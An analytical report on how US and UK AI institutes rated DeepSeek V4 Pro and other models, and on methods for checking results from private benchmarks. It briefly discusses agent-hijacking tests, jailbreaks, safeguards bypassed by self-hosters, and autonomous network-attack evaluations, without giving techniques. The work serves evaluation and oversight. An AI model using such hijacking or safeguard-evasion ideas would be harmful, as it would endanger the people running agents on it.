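CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

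A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the models' results, giving equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. V4 Pro got 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1260. For a gap of $\Delta$ points, the ratio of the odds is $10^{\Delta/400}$, so

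$$10^{199/400}\approx 3.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{460/400}\approx 14.$$

Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 had about 14 times. What that means in practice depends on the task:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The ratings for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 have 95% margins of 28 and 27 points. If those errors are independent, the gap between the two models is between 160 and 238 points, or 2.5 to 3.9 times the odds. V4 Pro scored 51 points above GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, but the margin for that difference is about 54 points, so the two may be equally capable.

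### From points to months

To express V4 Pro's rating as a lag in months, CAISI looked for an American model that performed similarly. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It also fitted straight lines to the ratings of the best American and Chinese models over time and concluded that the United States tended to lead by roughly eight months.

The estimate of eight months depends more on the choice of tests than on the stated margin of error. If GPT-5 also rates about 800, the American frontier gained 199 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or about 33 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of 28 points equals less than a month. But if a different set of tests had rated V4 Pro at 900, it would have been about five months behind, and at 999 it would have matched Opus 4.6, which was two months old.

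### Where the gap comes from

CAISI published scores on nine benchmarks. The weights below follow from its rule that every domain counts equally. The last column divides Opus 4.6's odds of success by V4 Pro's, so a number above 1 means Opus 4.6 did better.

| Benchmark | Weight | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Difference | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 20% | 46% | 32% | −14 | 1.8 |
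| PortBench (software) | 10% | 60% | 44% | −16 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 10% | 79% | 74% | −5 | 1.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 20% | 63% | 46% | −17 | 2.0 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 10% | 72% | 74% | +2 | 0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 10% | 91% | 90% | −1 | 1.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 92% | 97% | +5 | 0.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 95% | 96% | +1 | 0.8 |
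| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 94% | 96% | +2 | 0.7 |

On SWE-bench Verified and the five science and mathematics benchmarks, all of them public, V4 Pro scored an average of 0.7 points higher than Opus 4.6. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 it scored an average of 15.7 points lower. Those three benchmarks have half the total weight, and they account for the whole of V4 Pro's deficit. An outsider can see how much each of them matters by removing it and sharing the weight equally among the domains that are left:

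| Benchmarks counted | V4 Pro compared with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| All nine | 7.7 points lower |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 | 5.3 points lower |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench | 4.0 points lower |
| Without ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 0.6 points lower |

Percentages can hide differences near the top of the scale. Improving from 50% to 55% raises a model's odds of a correct answer by about a fifth, while improving from 92% to 97% almost triples them. CAISI's ratings use odds, so the comparison is repeated here in odds. On the three benchmarks where V4 Pro did badly, Opus 4.6's odds were on average 1.9 times as high (using the geometric mean). On the other six, V4 Pro's odds were about 1.3 times those of Opus 4.6. Most of that advantage comes from OTIS-AIME, which has only 30 problems, so a five-point lead is one and a half problems. Without OTIS-AIME, the two models are nearly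 level on the public tests.

The odds in the table are much closer together than CAISI's ratings imply. Averaged with CAISI's weights, they favour Opus 4.6 by a ratio of only 1.3, which corresponds to a gap of about 41 points instead of 199. A benchmark's total score dilutes differences between models, so this discrepancy doesn't mean that CAISI made a mistake. Suppose both models solve a third of the tasks every time and fail another third every time. On the rest, V4 Pro succeeds half the time and Opus 4.6 succeeds 76% of the time, as a gap of 199 points would predict. Their total scores are then 50% and 59%, an odds ratio of only 1.4.

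The published totals therefore aren't enough to recalculate the rating of 800. An outsider would need the results for each task, or at least the task difficulties CAISI estimated. According to *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, the total score contains all the information about ability in this kind of statistical model, so an outsider with the difficulties and the weights could work out V4 Pro's rating from its scores without seeing the tasks. CAISI has not released the difficulties with either of its reports.

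The chapter also cautions that ability has more than one dimension. CAISI's model gives each AI system one ability rating for all tasks, so it predicts that Opus 4.6 should beat V4 Pro on every benchmark, apart from chance. V4 Pro came out ahead on four of the nine, including all three in mathematics. A single rating or number of months can't show that a model is level in mathematics but well behind in hacking.

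The weights above are for the nine benchmarks in the table and may not apply to the chart behind the eight-month figure, which used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI didn't name the other seven benchmarks in its May report. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which CAISI completed in July, lists 15 benchmarks for a similar chart, including six older ones such as Cybench and Humanity's Last Exam. If CAISI also used those six in May, the three decisive benchmarks would have about a third of the weight in the chart, or less. But V4 Pro's rating can depend only on tests it took. If it took only the nine in the table, the three still account for about half the weight behind its rating.

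### Which of the tests are private

Outsiders have different access to each of the three decisive benchmarks, though all three are often described as private tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, for example, reported that V4 Pro did worse "in private testing" than DeepSeek suggested. CAISI described only two of its nine benchmarks as held-out, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, owns the semi-private set that CAISI used, so the foundation can run it too, not just the US government. CAISI called the set uncontaminated but noted that a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks. CAISI averaged the scores differently from ARC Prize, so its 46% isn't directly comparable with an official score.

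PortBench is CAISI's own test, and nobody outside the center can run it without CAISI's help. A model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden tests check the new version. In July CAISI gave V4 Pro's score as 43.8 ± 5.4, the widest margin of any result in its table. The margin appears to be one standard error, since the margin for GPQA-Diamond matches the standard error for 198 questions. If the standard error for Opus 4.6 was about 4 points, as it was for the later Opus 4.8, the 95% margin for the 16-point gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro is about 13 points. Opus 4.6 was probably better, but the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 29 points.

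CTF-Archive-Diamond is harder to classify. "Capture the flag" competitions, or CTFs, are contests in which people break into practice systems to find hidden strings. CAISI selected 285 difficult challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. It calls the platform "pwn.challenge", but the university's archive is the *CTF Archive* at pwn.college, which is open source and available on GitHub. According to *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025), the archive is useful because the contests usually last only a day or two and the challenges are laborious to rebuild afterwards.

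CAISI didn't include CTF-Archive-Diamond among its held-out tests in May, and in July it called the benchmark public. An outsider can probably get the underlying challenges, but CAISI's reports don't list which 285 it chose. Public challenges are also prone to contamination, because competitors often post their solutions online. V4 Pro's low score on this benchmark is evidence about its hacking ability, but it can't show how the model does on material no developer has seen.

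The 32% is partly an estimate, because V4 Pro attempted only some of the 285 challenges and CAISI used its item response model to infer the score on the full set. Such an estimate is reasonable if the model fits well, but it isn't separate evidence for V4 Pro's rating, because the same method produced both. CAISI doesn't say how many challenges V4 Pro attempted or why it didn't attempt the rest, and it gives no margin of error for the result. If the score were a plain percentage from 50 challenges, the difference from Opus 4.6 would have a margin of error of about 14 points, as large as the difference itself. An estimate that takes difficulty into account could be more precise.

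### The explanations CAISI promised

In May CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, and a fuller account of its rating method "in the near future". By late November neither seemed to have appeared as a separate document. The closest thing is the July assessment of GLM-5.2.

The July assessment adds that a PortBench score is the maximum percentage of hidden tests that the rewritten tool passed. In CAISI's item response model, each result is either correct or incorrect, but a tool might pass 70% of its tests. CAISI hasn't explained whether it counted each hidden test as a separate task, set a pass mark or adapted the model to partial scores, and each choice could give V4 Pro a different rating.

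The July assessment gives more detail on the trend lines. CAISI fitted them only to frontier models, meaning those with a higher rating than any earlier model from the same country, and started with OpenAI's o1. It also drew confidence bands around the lines. It didn't repeat the weights or explain how it imputed missing scores. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, and the abstract reasoning domain with it, so the July ratings may not be comparable with those from May. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) referred readers to "prior published reports" for the method.

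According to the July assessment, CAISI switched off the developer's system-level safeguards for the capability tests of GPT-5.5 so that the model would refuse less. The July scores for GPT-5.5 round to the same figures as the May scores, so they probably come from the same runs. An outsider who repeats the May tests with the public version of GPT-5.5 may see more refusals on hacking tasks, so a score below 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond wouldn't prove CAISI wrong.

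### Did the tests expose a weakness or create one?

DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own technical report, and on those V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. A developer has a reason to choose tests that suit its model. Contamination may also have raised V4 Pro's scores on those tests, and the model did much worse on the held-out ones. CAISI states that it committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand and didn't choose them according to the results.

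CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is an unlikely explanation for the result. But GPQA-Diamond consists of single questions, so this check would not have revealed a problem with long agent tasks. For those, CAISI used the standard agent scaffold in Inspect, with a limit of one million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Weighted tokens count output in full and input at a discount. CAISI's reports don't show how often V4 Pro reached that limit.

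Critics point out that the tests with the largest gaps are also the hardest for outsiders to check, and that the body reporting them has an interest in the result. The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". When CAISI published its earlier DeepSeek evaluation, NIST quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese institute with its own private benchmark could report the opposite result, and outsiders would have no direct way to tell which was right.

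According to its July assessment, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers but accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Private tasks therefore left CAISI's servers only when it tested American models. There is no evidence that any developer trained on these tasks, but if any leaked this way, American models would be more likely to benefit.

The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini help test both readings. It averaged only 2.3 points below Opus 4.6 on the six public benchmarks, but was 14 points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 19 lower on PortBench. (Its ARC-AGI-2 run had technical problems, so it has no score there.) V4 Pro's pattern is almost the same. If CAISI had built its tests to make Chinese models look bad, an American model should not have dropped just as far on them.

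The same comparison weakens the case that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. Those tests are easy enough that a weaker model can score close to a stronger one even without training on them. Where most scores are above 90%, even a large difference in ability changes the result by only a few points. In CAISI's rating model, a task that V4 Pro solves half the time gives more than six times as much information about its ability as one it solves 96% of the time. Contamination may still have raised V4 Pro's public scores, or those of both models, but the gap between public and private results isn't enough to show that it did.

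CAISI also reported results in DeepSeek's favour. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found that it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, the difference ranged from 53% less to 41% more. An agency that only wanted to discredit the model could have left these results out. The cost comparison is easier to check than the eight-month lag, because it excludes PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI published the token prices it used.

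DeepSeek and CAISI disagree less than their charts suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, which puts V4 about "3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. CAISI's estimate of eight months is two months above the top of that range.

### Other estimates of the gap

Several organisations have published estimates of their own, but they compare different models on different dates.

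| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 with the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro with US models, in five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
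| UK AISI | July 2026 | Leading open-weight models with closed ones, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own capabilities index. For each day, it calculates how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The average lag is seven months, close to CAISI's figure, but the data end before V4 Pro's release, so they show only that an eight-month lag would have been normal.

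The ratings in the index are also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. Between April and November 2025, the American frontier rose by about seven points, or roughly one a month. At that rate, the interval covers about six months of progress.

Epoch AI's May estimate is more recent but compares open-weight with closed models, regardless of country. It is still relevant because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight index points, which it likened to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out about eight months apart, but open-weight models lagged by only four months on average. This is probably because a strong new American model widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag in months grows only as time passes. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every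 model's score and still report different lags in months.

UK AISI's estimate is the closest thing to a second official opinion, because the institute ran its own tests on V4 Pro. It used short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, and long attacks on simulated networks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This is good evidence that V4 Pro was behind at hacking, and the UK has less at stake than the US in the contest with China. But the estimate covers only cyber tasks and also includes GLM-5.2, a newer model. UK AISI hasn't made those tasks public either.

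The Decoder thought that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly constant one. CAISI doesn't claim in its text that the gap is growing. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points on 24 April, ten more than DeepSeek-V3.2 and two fewer than Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that ranking is right, V4 Pro was not the best Chinese model available, and a lag measured from V4 Pro would slightly overstate how far behind China was.

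Later figures from the same index show how much a private company's methods can matter. On 26 October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the top American model. About a month later, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap six times as large. Ahmed also cites an Epoch estimate that puts the lag at six to seven months.

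### How much an outsider can confirm

An outsider with enough computing power can run V4 Pro on the six public benchmarks, starting with GPQA-Diamond, where CAISI and DeepSeek already agree. The July assessment gives details missing from the May report. For example, CAISI used 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and only the olympiad questions from FrontierScience. Prompts need particular care because, when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on the mathematics benchmarks, a custom prompt from the developer changed the results by 5% to 10%, more than most of the gaps between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

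An outsider could use these tests to confirm that V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5, which matched or beat it on all six in CAISI's table, and that it is about level with Opus 4.6 on public material. The tests can't establish an eight-month lag, because on their own they would suggest a lag nearer two months.

For hacking, an outsider can compare V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on challenges from the Arizona State archive. This would be a replication unless CAISI releases its list of 285 challenges, but a large gap would support CAISI's finding. ARC Prize's public puzzles allow a similar check on abstract reasoning, with a greater risk of contamination. If the outsider confirmed the public scores and the gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond but ignored both held-out tests, V4 Pro would still be 4 points behind Opus 4.6 under equal domain weights. It would then be more than two months behind the frontier, though an outsider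 couldn't convert the 4 points into months without results for each task.

Outsiders have to take CAISI's word for other parts of the claim. They can't inspect PortBench for faulty tasks or see how CAISI used its partial scores in the ratings. They don't know which CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges V4 Pro attempted, and CAISI's report doesn't cite a dated record of when it committed to the benchmarks. The available evidence supports a lag of three to nine months, so CAISI's estimate of eight is plausible but near the top of that range.

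## Withholding a test, and checking results that rest on withheld tests

Outsiders must take part of the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro on trust, because CAISI keeps the PortBench test private. Institutes have good reasons to keep some tests private, but each reason applies to only some of the material, and several weaken with time. An institute can also let others check a private test without publishing it.

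### Why institutes withhold material

The Canadian post on reporting lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, findings that would help attackers, and test sets that developers might train on. ISED does not list confidential information from the companies whose models the institutes test, although the institutes also keep material private to protect that information.

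The case for withholding a test is strongest when the answers themselves are dangerous. A marking guide for a question about making a weapon has to state what a useful answer would contain, so publishing the guide would reveal the answer. Other tests in the same fields carry less risk. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI used in July 2026, measures whether models can exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. An institute that withholds a hacking task therefore needs a more specific reason than the subject. One such reason is that developers could use a realistic practice network to train models to hack, even if the network contained no secret information.

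Working jailbreaks are the clearest example of findings that help attackers. ISED warns that full publication would give the public a playbook for attacking the tested model. The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak, and publishing it after that does less harm. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, but secrecy also protects less because, as CAISI notes, people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards. Secrecy protects more against hijacking, because the victim runs the agent and the attacker only plants text for it to read. Publishing a hijacking attack on an open-weight model could harm anyone who has built an agent on it.

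CAISI took 31 of the attacks in HijackEval, its private hijacking test, from public sources and developed others with an automated system that searches for weaknesses in each model. Publishing a list of the 31 would reveal little, since attackers can already find them. CAISI has a better reason to keep the tailored attacks private, because they are new.

Contamination can justify withholding even harmless questions, but only while the institute still uses them. Once every leading model solves a task, keeping it secret protects very little. Some of UK AISI's cyber tasks are close to that point. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite every time, even with a low token limit. But AISI also reuses old tasks to compare new models with earlier ones, so it would lose part of its historical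 record if developers trained on them.

Confidentiality can cover a developer's weights, its plans for an unreleased model, or the hidden reasoning in a transcript. It does not justify withholding tasks the institute wrote itself. Outsiders will find this reason for withholding the hardest to judge, because the developer decides what is confidential and may benefit if an unflattering result stays private. The reason mostly does not apply to open-weight models, since an institute can download the weights without an agreement.

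### Who sees the withheld material

ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse a model. Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, may receive more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings so that they can fix the weaknesses. Anthropic, for example, reports that findings from CAISI and UK AISI helped it strengthen its tools against misuse.

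This arrangement gets urgent information to the people who can act on it. But the developer, which has the largest stake in the result, sees more of the evidence than a customer deciding whether to buy the model. Independent researchers count as the public unless an institute agrees to vet them. ISED allows dangerous datasets to be shared with carefully vetted people who have a legitimate need, but it doesn't set out how a researcher could apply.

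### Canary strings and partial release

An evaluator who publishes a dataset can try to keep it out of training data by adding a canary string, a long random string that appears nowhere else, to every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on those files or on a page that quoted the string.

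Canary strings depend on developers' cooperation, and they fail when someone copies a question to a forum without the string. A model that can't recite the string may still have seen the questions. ISED mentions canary strings as one way to detect contamination, but considers it difficult to keep anything public out of training data.

ISED therefore proposes that evaluators publish only part of each benchmark. The private part gives at least one uncontaminated score, and a model that does much better on the public part may have trained on it. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ tasks, the evaluator withholds a random share $h$ of them, and a model solves a share $p$. The 95% margin for the gap between its public and private scores is roughly

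$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N\,h(1-h)}},$$

which is smallest when $h$ is one half. With 400 tasks and a model that solves half of them, the margins are:

| Share withheld | Private tasks | Margin for the private score | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 15.5 points | 16.3 points |
| 25% | 100 | 9.8 points | 11.3 points |
| 50% | 200 | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 90% | 360 | 5.2 points | 16.3 points |

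An even split is best for detecting contamination, but it gives developers 200 tasks to learn from. ISED points out that they can also use released tasks to generate similar ones for training. A model trained on those may improve on the private tasks too, closing the gap between public and private scores that would have revealed the problem. ISED concludes that evaluators can reduce the risk substantially only by withholding a large proportion of tasks, though outsiders then have few to inspect for errors. Evaluators still disagree about the right share. AgentHarm's developers withheld a third of its test tasks, while Epoch AI withholds more than 96% of FrontierMath.

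### Checks that keep the test private

When a dataset is too dangerous to publish, ISED wants evaluators to explain how they made and validated it, and to provide metadata and possibly synthetic examples, which are mock tasks without the dangerous content. CAISI gives some metadata for its private test of safeguards against hacking requests. The test has 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. A reader can calculate from the number alone that a model that complied with none of them might still comply with up to about 11% of similar requests.

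Metadata helps readers judge how precise a score is and what it covers, but they have to trust that the description is accurate. Mock tasks may also differ in quality from the real ones, because authors will probably check an example for publication more carefully than each task in a private set.

An institute could use a cryptographic hash to prove that it didn't change a test after seeing the results. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which has 64 characters when written out for the common function SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Before the test, the institute joins its dataset $D$ to a long random number $r$ and publishes

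$$c=\text{SHA-256}(r\,\Vert\,D).$$

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the tasks and checking their guesses against $c$. If the institute later shows $r$ and $D$ to an inspector, the inspector can recompute $c$ and confirm that nothing has changed. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro beforehand. A dated hash of its test plan would have let someone check that.

A matching hash doesn't show that the tasks were good or that the institute ran them. The institute could publish hashes of ten versions and later reveal only the most convenient version, so it would need to keep all its hashes in one public list.

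Hashing each task separately would also allow a small audit. Suppose an institute publishes hashes for its 50 hacking tasks, and an outsider picks ten at random to inspect. If five of the 50 are faulty, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

$$1-\binom{45}{10}\Big/\binom{50}{10}\approx 69\%.$$

The institute would have to retire those ten tasks unless the outsider kept them confidential.

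A third party with a security clearance or a confidentiality agreement could read all the tasks, run the scorer and go through the transcripts. This could reveal errors that a hash or a general description would not, such as a wrong answer key or a forgotten setup script. The public would then have to trust the inspector, so it would need to know who chose and paid them and whether anyone could block their report. OpenAI had the power to block parts of METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Competent inspectors can also disagree. The two groups that reviewed SWE-bench Pro differed by 49 in their counts of broken tasks.

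### Testing on data the tester never sees

In remote testing, an outsider sends a program to the data's owner instead of receiving the data. The outsider writes the program using mock data in the same format. The owner checks that the program won't leak anything, runs it on the real data and returns the result. The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, a software library for this kind of work. OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI used PySyft to show that third parties could study the training data of a non-public language model. The UK government page *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* describes a similar arrangement in which outside researchers send questions to a server without seeing the information on it.

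An outsider could use this method to run a new scorer on an institute's stored answers and see whether the total changes. But they would have to anticipate faults, because they couldn't read the answers. Someone who hadn't thought of a model writing "2.0" instead of "2" would probably repeat the mistake in the new scorer.

The owner also has to limit the questions, since someone with enough results could reconstruct parts of the data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists differential privacy among the techniques OpenMined uses. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any single record.

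The outsider still has to trust the owner to run the right program on the right data. A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. It is a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner and can produce a signed record of the program it ran. A developer can put a model in the enclave and an evaluator can add a test without either seeing the other's material.

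OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, using Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial had nothing secret to protect, because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset. A pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August went further by hiding the weights of Google's Gemini model from the evaluator and the evaluator's prompts from Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the pilot as the first of its kind.

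Such a test protects against contamination without relying on the developer's promise not to look at the prompts. The public still can't judge from it whether the hidden prompts were any good. Readers also need evidence that the model in the enclave was the one the developer sells.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026 to develop ways of running evaluations when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential (CAISI, 2026). The results are supposed to inform voluntary standards, for example on measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. The agreement covers research into methods and doesn't give outsiders access to CAISI's existing tests. CAISI does not seem to have published any evaluation carried out under the agreement.

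### NIST's blind-data platform

NIST tests models on blind data through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which is run by a part of NIST other than CAISI. Data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them and publishes named results with measures of uncertainty. Anyone who accepts the rules can participate, so an outside group could in principle contribute a test.

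AITE started with three image tasks. The results below are for an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025, and lower scores are better.

| Test | Trials | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the state of a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor device | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 |
| Checking whether software identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 |
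| Spotting public safety events in video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.07 |

NIST's *AITE Overview* shows that NIST publishes a plan for each test, so outsiders can read about the task and the scoring, but they still can't check why a model got the score it did. In the genetics test, the model has to judge whether all the variants in an image are correct, and the score combines the rate of wrongly accepted cases with the rate of wrongly rejected ones. If the score is a plain average of the two rates, a coin flip would score about 0.5, so the model did worse than guessing. It may have misread the images, or something may have gone wrong with the prompt or the labels. Only NIST can look at the individual cases to find out.

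The platform is in use on a small scale. NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August 2026, and in mid-August its *AITE Test Results* listed only "Example Model 1". NIST plans to accept a very limited number of additional tests and models in the first phase.

Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes AITE as focused on model safety, but none of the first three tasks involves hacking or weapons. According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST protects submissions as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive material that isn't classified, so an institute with a classified test would need another platform.

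With AITE, readers can be confident that every model was given the same test and that developers had no chance to train on the data. Readers still have to trust that NIST and the data provider got the questions and answers right. NIST also warns that results from so few datasets may not carry over to new ones.

### GLM-5.2: two institutes, one model

A second institute can test the same model with its own materials. CAISI and UK AISI both did this with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. In an assessment released on 17 July, CAISI (2026) rated it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber, which puts it about six months behind the American frontier overall and four months behind in cyber. UK AISI tested only cyber. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag for leading open-weight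 models at four to seven months.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | ExploitBench (41 flaws) and CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 challenges), plus older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench | 70 narrow tasks and several simulated network attacks |
| Access for outsiders | Mostly public | Private |
| Limits | 300 messages per ExploitBench task, 1 million weighted tokens per CTF challenge | Five attempts per narrow task with 2.5 million tokens each, up to 100 million tokens per network attack |
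| Closest match in cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on network attacks |

The two sets have no named test in common. They probably measure some of the same skills, because AISI's narrow tasks resemble the challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond. Some tasks could also be alike, but outsiders can't compare them while AISI keeps its tasks private.

The institutes' agreement on cyber counts as a replication because they asked the same question with mostly different materials. They also ran the model differently. CAISI used a compressed version on its own servers, and AISI did not use Z.ai's own service. A faulty task or bad installation at one institute is therefore unlikely to explain why both found Opus 4.6 the closest match on short tasks.

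The match is only approximate. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 39% in July and Opus 4.6 at 46% in May. The margin of error on that 7-point difference is about 8 points, so the models may be equal or Opus 4.6 may be clearly better. AISI found a larger lag on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacks hacking skill or because it struggles with long tasks in general.

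The institutes are not fully independent of each other either. They work together closely, and CAISI ran its agents with UK AISI's Inspect, so a fault in shared software could affect both results. Neither institute tested GLM-5.2 against a network with active defenders, so their agreement doesn't show how dangerous the model would be on such a network.

The British tests do not replicate CAISI's overall rating, but outsiders can check part of it with public benchmarks. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, citing PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%, a gap more than twice the margin of error. Anyone who can run both models could test CAISI's objection without PortBench, though SWE-bench Verified has many faulty tasks and contamination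 may have affected both scores.

The institutes' findings on safeguards are also consistent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which are not openly malicious. AISI reported that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. Only CAISI tested biology and hijacking. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, and none of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it.

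GLM-5.2 also has two official scores on ExploitBench. CAISI's report gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9, while UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives 24%. The gap of about 2.6 points is slightly larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 2.5 points if both scores are equally precise, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The institutes don't explain the gap, which may come from a change in settings or in the number of runs. An outsider could investigate it using the open weights and the public benchmark, without any private material.

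### UK AISI's simulated network attack

UK AISI built "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a long attack on a company network by itself. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version of the model, which AISI calls a newer checkpoint, completed it in 6 of 10.

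Ten attempts give a very imprecise success rate. An exact 95% interval for 3 successes runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025.$$

The lower end is the success rate at which a model would complete the attack three or more times in only 2.5% of sets of ten attempts. At the upper end, it would complete the attack three times or fewer equally rarely. The same method gives these intervals for the models AISI tested:

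| Model | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

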